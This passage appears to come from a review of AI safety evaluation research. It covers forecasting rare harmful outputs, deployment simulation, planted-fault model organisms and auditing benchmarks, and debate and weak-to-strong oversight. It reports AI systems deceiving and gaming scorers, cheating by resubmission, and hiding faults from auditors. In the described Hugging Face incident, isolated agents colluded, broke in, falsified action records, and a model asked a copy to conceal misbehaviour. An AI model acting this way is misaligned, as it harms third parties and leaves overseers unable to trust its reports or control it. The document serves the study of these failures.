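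6. Convert that score back to a probability, *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and in the Gumbel pattern ln *S* falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation probabilities follow this pattern, but they expect it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

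As a simplified example, take two points instead of ten. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. Between those points −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts, which gives a forecast of 4.6 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A developer would therefore expect users to find prompts that succeed far more often than any in the tests, where the highest rate was about 1 per cent.

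To test the method, the team had a model write up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method, so it leans towards caution but would still falsely reassure a developer in those cases.

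Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out the many other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

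In another experiment, which involved no attacker, the team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They then forecast how likely the worst of these prompts was to make Claude choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. When no system prompt in the test sample had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The method had much less of an advantage in these cases, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

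The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but checking it at that scale would have required generating millions or billions of prompts.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extrapolation depends on good estimates for individual prompts, which require many samples when the probabilities are small. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 500 replies has a 95 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. Such prompts are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose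 the most likely next word, but 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a second model that misbehaves more often. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model under test gives reply *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the same probability for the second model, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

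P(harm) = Σ *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the total unchanged, provided the second model can produce every harmful reply that the model being tested can. The right-hand side is now an average over the second model's replies, so researchers can estimate it by sampling from that model and giving each harmful reply the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 10,000 under the model being tested and one in ten under the second model. A sample of 500 replies from the second model would contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. Dividing their total weight of 0.05 by 500 gives the correct probability, one in 10,000.

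Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Their reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per prompt, so the comparison is weak for much rarer behaviour.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of preparing the second model. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 per cent of the estimates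 for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. However, both models are small, and the events were suited to verification and did not resemble an agent's dangerous actions.

The main danger is that the second model fails often, but rarely in the ways the model under test is most likely to fail. Suppose the model under test can reach the same harm by two routes, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 9 in 100,000. The second model takes the rarer route one time in ten, but the more common route only once in a million replies. A sample of 500 replies from the second model would contain about 50 harmful ones, almost certainly all from the rarer route, and the estimate would be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true risk. The formula remains correct on average only because about one such sample in 2,000 would include a reply from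 the more common route, with a weight of 90 that would push the estimate up to 18 per cent. Researchers who ran the method several times would probably see consistent results and have no reason to suspect an error. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and try to limit it by monitoring how unequal the weights are, but the weights cannot reveal a route that never appears in the sample.

Importance sampling also requires the probability that each model assigns to each reply. Angell's team needed access to the tested model's internal parameters as well, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

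### Replaying real conversations

A precise failure rate on test prompts is of limited use if people send different prompts. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper bound on failures in real use unless one assumes some connection between the test prompts and the real ones. Without that assumption, a model could be safe on every test prompt and fail on nearly all others. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

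OpenAI has tried to close this gap with Deployment Simulation, which replaces test prompts with real conversations. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, an automated grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

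Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the strictest test, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main analysis uses the April forecasts, so it relies on work they finished after the release.

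The forecasts had mixed success, as six of the 20 categories show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
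| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times for its forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. The team traced most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove.

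A forecast should also be more accurate than methods that take less work. The simplest is to assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. The March forecasts had not beaten it either. The team also projected rates for nine categories from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Deployment Simulation was more accurate in six of the nine and better on average (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts projections after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, even though the correction favoured Challenging Prompts.

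OpenAI puts more weight on behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Among those, Deployment Simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 categories. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which rates will change, and picking them out afterwards puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage. The better argument for the simulation is that a developer who always assumes no change will never receive a warning, whereas the simulation correctly forecast that the rate of invented tool results would triple.

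Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations the figure was at least 98.9 per cent.

OpenAI says that its Deployment Simulation experiments still could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one example on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. If a failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which would apply the idea behind importance sampling to conversations instead of replies.

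The check against real traffic can also miss the grader's errors, because the same grader scores the simulated replies before release and the real ones after it. If the grader missed half of the deceptive replies in both sets, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate was twice as high. Agreement shows that simulated replies resemble real ones, but the grader needs separate validation.

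### Whether unseen failures resemble the observed ones

Each of these methods uses observable failures to estimate those that researchers can't observe. This works only if both come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, treating test prompts and later prompts as random draws from the same distribution.

For fairly common failures, the OpenAI data suggest that old conversations can reasonably stand in for new ones. When GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and from its own, no category's rate differed by more than about 2.5 times. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. But these were closely related models doing similar work, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same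 accuracy after a jump in what a model can do, since people don't ask an old model to do things that only a new one can.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a rare failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the most effective rewording. The team could still predict the worst cases among unseen prompts after measuring a random 30 per cent of the rewordings. The test was favourable, however, because most requests probably had rewordings in both the measured and unseen groups.

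Tail estimates also depend on where the prompts come from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an explicit mathematical distribution and approach rare behaviour in steps. At each step, they find the most extreme fraction of replies, say a tenth, and generate more prompts that produce replies at least that extreme. With a tenth at each step, five steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive replies from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the probabilities varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They therefore present their figures as a common scale for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

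The assumption is least safe when a failure has its own separate cause. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail, for reasons unrelated to its ordinary mistakes. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss the phrase 99.9 per cent of the time, and the ten highest scores would then give no sign of it. Importance sampling could give an accurate, very low probability of failure for every prompt in the test without revealing the phrase. Even a simulation with a million conversations would miss it 37 per cent of the time. Once an attacker had found the phrase and shared it, its frequency before release would no longer predict how often it was used.

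Language models give testers more to measure than flight software, which either fails or doesn't, because the probability of a bad reply can rise detectably before anyone sees one. This helps with failures that become gradually more likely from prompt to prompt, but not with failures that have no milder form.

### From outputs to harm

These methods forecast a model's outputs, but a harmful output leads to actual harm only if someone reads it, believes it or acts on it, and succeeds. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million requests, a billion requests a day will produce about 1,000 such replies. If one in 1,000 of those leads to an injury, there will be about one injury a day, but if one in a billion does, there will be about one every 2,700 years. The same forecast of outputs would be equally accurate in both cases.

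Bad outputs are therefore a surrogate for harm, as injuries are for deaths in Waymo's record. A new model might halve the number of dangerous replies by refusing crude requests from curious people, while still answering the few users who could carry out an attack. The studies described here cannot establish trial-level surrogacy, because they grade replies without tracking what users did with them.

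When a model acts for itself, its output can be the damaging act, as in Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes a company's live database. Replaying real tasks to forecast such acts would be dangerous if the agent could use real tools, so OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, asking a third model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first the simulated version passed as the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, after the imitating model received the relevant code, the original session and records of past tool responses. The simulation can therefore show fairly realistically that an agent would issue a destructive command, but the damage would depend on backups, permissions and how quickly somebody notices.

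## Models trained to have known faults: stand-ins for catastrophes nobody has observed

Forecasts based on ordinary test prompts can miss a fault that has a separate cause, such as a rare phrase that always makes a model misbehave. Measuring how often a safety test misses such faults is also hard, because nobody knows which released models have them. Researchers can instead deliberately train a fault into a model and check whether the test finds it. They call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

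The ideal trial would apply a safety measure to a random half of many released models and count the catastrophes in each half. Researchers instead plant a known fault in a model to stand in for the catastrophe, then test whether the measure finds or removes the fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives two reasons for planting faults. When misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the true answer, and they struggle to control for confounders.

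Planting a fault in a model allows a clean comparison with a copy that lacks it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained five faults into copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy argues against shutting down AI systems, for example, and another leaves out a danger that the user has mentioned. Each fault appears only when the system prompt suggests that oversight is low. Every faulty model has a control, trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. The two models start as identical copies, so the comparison doesn't need chance to balance its groups, as medical trials do because patients differ. The control also exposes false alarms, since a detector that flags both models must be reacting to something other than the fault.

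### The hidden-objective game of 2025

In an auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers have planted in it. In the best-known game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it exploited flaws in the scoring of its work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

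With only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model, so the game provides evidence about only one fault, however many teams play it. In another 2025 game, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Games with human investigators also take a lot of work to set up, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) estimates that building the model for the first game took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though he thought he could build a similar one in 1.5 to 3. He proposes using AI agents as the investigators and measuring the field's progress by their success rate on a standard set of faulty models.

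### Fifty-six faulty models

AuditBench is a set of models with known faults. To build it, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some faults, such as constant flattery, show in many conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaves normally with everyone else.

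The team planted each fault in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. Questions about the fault often led the resulting models to reveal it, so the team trained them further to discourage this, using two methods, one more effective than the other. Combining the 14 faults with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of further training gave 56 models.

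The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the planted fault. The team ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rate for some of those tools, each given to the agent in addition to ordinary conversation.

| Tool | Investigations that found the fault |
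|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations from Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

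Text continuation, the best tool, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models whose faults were planted by training on documents, but its average implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own fault tends to reproduce them when it continues plain text. To some extent, then, the tool detects how the researchers planted the fault, and a fault that arose in ordinary training would leave no such documents to reproduce.

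Models trained on conversations and given the more effective concealment training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates can replace the invented percentages in Kaur's example of a red-team campaign. Investigations with the best tool miss 42 per cent of the planted faults. Even if they never accused a sound model, a failed investigation would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.42, lowering a 50 per cent chance only to 30 per cent. At the average success rate for the hardest models, the chance would fall only to 44 per cent. Any false accusations would make a failed investigation even less informative, but AuditBench's success rates don't measure those because every model in it has a planted fault.

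### Quick tests of an auditing tool

Full investigations are slow and expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using two cheaper scores. For one, a language model read a tool's output in a single pass and made ten guesses at the fault. For the other, a grader that knew the fault judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence of it. These scores are proxies for success in a full investigation, and researchers can check them because the faults were planted.

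The quick tests were unreliable. Some tools that scored well on them did not help the investigating agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered the basic version of text continuation, the agent never used it. The agent could also fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted fault was a tendency to write programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

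A tool can also displace better work. With the Petri records, the agent found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without them. But it found a model's hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions to the model themselves. Like a drug, useful evidence can have side effects that a test of the evidence alone would not detect.

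Commenting on Marks's proposal in 2025, Fabien Roger argued that full audits were mainly useful as a final check. As he understood it, the hidden-objective game produced no big surprises about which techniques worked best. That may be true of one model, but AuditBench gives reason not to assume it holds for others. AuditBench's averages are only partly a test on new faults, because the team had refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models.

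### Removing faults that nobody planted

A safety measure may also be meant to remove a fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted deceptive behaviour in language models and found that it survived safety training. Planted faults are therefore not always easy to remove.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked instead with ten weaknesses that small open models already had, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Because nobody had planted these weaknesses, they had no answer key and used public benchmarks in its place.

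For each weakness, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the resulting score to choose its next method. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

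The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. To check for over-optimisation, the researchers hid one benchmark for each weakness from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten weaknesses. The chosen methods also did better in almost all of the Petri audits, which were not used to choose them. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

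Higher scores did not always go with better behaviour in the audits. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged novel. Scores were as good as before or better, but in the Petri audits the new method did worse on sycophancy, though much better on power-seeking.

The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it looks. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the weaknesses. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing scores. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky measurements. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents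 closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the people 20 per cent. The paper's chart of that comparison compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which widens the difference. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison.

They also searched for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. They reported none of the 39 as results. However, they used Claude Opus 4.8 both to run the agents and to confirm the cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared weights and training may make correlated errors, and that optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. The hidden benchmarks offer some protection against such errors, but only for weaknesses that somebody already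 knows how to measure.

In an early test on a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, while the released model closed 72 per cent. The agent was optimising its score in the Petri audits, so the result was measured with the same kind of audit it was optimising for.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

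The main objection to planted faults is that they may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, since they planted their faults with narrow extra training. Earlier work had shown that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. *How to train your model organism* cites a 2026 finding by Szablewski and colleagues that results from tools for reading a model's internals depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the faulty model.

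Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Marks, argued that current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so provoking them into misbehaving works well. He doesn't expect provocation to work on the systems that worry him most, so a tool that succeeds on today's test models might be of little use on those systems.

Some evidence also suggests that planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and most investigations of the hardest group failed. The ten natural weaknesses that Chen and colleagues studied were visible on public benchmarks, and half an hour of training reduced them. But this comparison has a selection effect, because researchers can study only the natural faults that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the ones that remain. A planted fault could be harder to detect than every known natural fault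 and still be easier to detect than the unknown ones.

One way to make the stand-ins more realistic is to plant the cause of a fault and let the fault develop. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the training data showed a model confirming users' answers, all of them correct, which could teach it to confirm wrong answers too. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether a faulty model's internal activity looks natural. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with many different kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model. None of this establishes how well the results carry over to natural faults, which would require comparing the tools on both planted and natural faults.

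### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In a serious natural failure in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, concludes that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automated scorer, in order to fool it.

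About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. As far as METR understands, the research model was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The agents' aim resembles faults that researchers had already planted in models. The model in the 2025 game had a reward-hacking objective, and one of the faults in AuditBench's models is faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The benchmark's makers put the share of impossible tasks among OpenAI's at 30 to 40 per cent, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

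An AuditBench investigator, however, questions one model in conversation, while this attack involved hundreds of agents working together over several days. Of 533 agents using the message board well before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went along to help the group. An audit of a single copy could easily miss behaviour that depends on other agents being present.

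These agents also concealed their behaviour differently from AuditBench's models, which hide a fault from whoever questions them. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and often wrote openly about doing so. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and may have judged the agents too charitably.

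Earlier testing had given a partial warning. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published on 26 June, METR (2026) had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. OpenAI had also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

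The evaluation therefore identified the kind of behaviour involved but did not predict a coordinated attack. METR had concentrated on what the model could do, and its evaluation did not cover the research model behind most of the attack. METR even took the open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so.

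OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour before the attack. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, erased the agents' message board and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up new boards. Auditing games count a fault as found when an investigator names it, but here the attack went ahead even though people had found part of the problem.

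## Debate and weak-supervisor experiments: judging work the judges cannot check

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what an audit should find, but nobody has a known correct verdict to check against for a new scientific argument or a million lines of code that an AI system has just written. A company could still run a randomised trial by giving an AI assistant to half of its programmers. But if its reviewers can't tell good code from code that merely looks good, the company can only record what they approve.

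Suppose half of the programs written without the assistant are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of good programs and 30 per cent of bad ones, or 60 per cent overall. With the assistant, approvals rise to 80 per cent. The share of good programs may have risen to five-sixths, or it may still be a half, with the assistant making bad programs so convincing that reviewers now approve 70 per cent of them. Both explanations predict exactly 80 per cent, so enrolling more programmers would not help to choose between them.

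Researchers in the field of scalable oversight get round this by using questions whose answers they know and withholding those answers from a weaker judge. The judge stands in for a person overseeing a system that knows more than any human does. The researchers then vary the help the judge receives, either by assigning human judges to different kinds of help or by running the same AI judge on the same question with each kind.

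### Sandwiching

The basic design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of a weaker group of people and that of a stronger one. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the weaker group using a model to try to match the stronger group's performance.

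For example, people with no medical training might answer 50 per cent of medical questions correctly on their own and 70 per cent with a model's help, while doctors answer 90 per cent. The help has closed half of the gap between the untrained people and the doctors. The doctors take no part until the scoring, because the aim is to find a kind of help that works without them. If such help exists, doctors might use it themselves when a system knows more medicine than they do.

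### Weak-to-strong training

In 2023 Burns and colleagues replaced the non-experts with a small AI model and made it the teacher of a larger one. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the weak model on correct answers and measure its accuracy.
2. Have it label new questions, mistakes included.
3. Train the strong model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find the best result it could have reached.

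The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 85 per cent, the PGR is 15/25, or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0. A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have the relevant ability, which even faulty labels can bring out.

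Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on raising this score. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

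The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, and a server returned the PGR for each. Calculating the PGR requires the correct answers, so no server could return it for questions that nobody can answer. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence about what a search can achieve when its predictions can be scored against known answers.

The results on new tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. On Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, one of the leading methods produced a gain of half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

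The agents also found ways to cheat that depended on the answers being checkable. In the mathematics task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

### Debate up to 2024

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Debate should help the judge if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because an honest debater can then point out flaws that the judge would have missed in a false argument. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions.

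In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people hold short debates about long reading passages, but this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that was hidden from the judge. Debate then beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and colleagues got debate to work with language models, again with a hidden passage, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But in another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

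Hiding the passage probably explains part of the difference. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge follow an argument that is too hard for them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that the experiments that favoured debate assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such a consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the same model chose its own answers and were right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always believed it would be right 90 per cent of the time too. Assigning wrong answers makes sense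 as a model of a dishonest adviser, but experiments that do this don't show that debate improves on ordinary advice.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and a stronger model, the proposer, defended an answer it had chosen. In the debate version, a critic also read the answer and argued that it was right or wrong, whichever it believed. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

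The measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's score for recognising correct answers and its score for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table gives debate's gain over consultancy and the share of problems each model could solve on its own.

| Task | Debaters (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
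| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The first two rows have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability but very different results. In the three successes, the judge checked the critic's claims, and the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two failures, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, treating its view as testimony to summarise.

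Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This reduction is especially valuable if the verdict serves as a proxy reward. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less effort.

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing a critic and judge for these two conditions before relying on them. They present the conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Testing whether a critic is better than a judge requires known correct answers, so a developer would have to run the test on checkable problems and assume the result holds for problems that can't be checked.

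### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 participants, who judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a related claim over three short turns, and the participant chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

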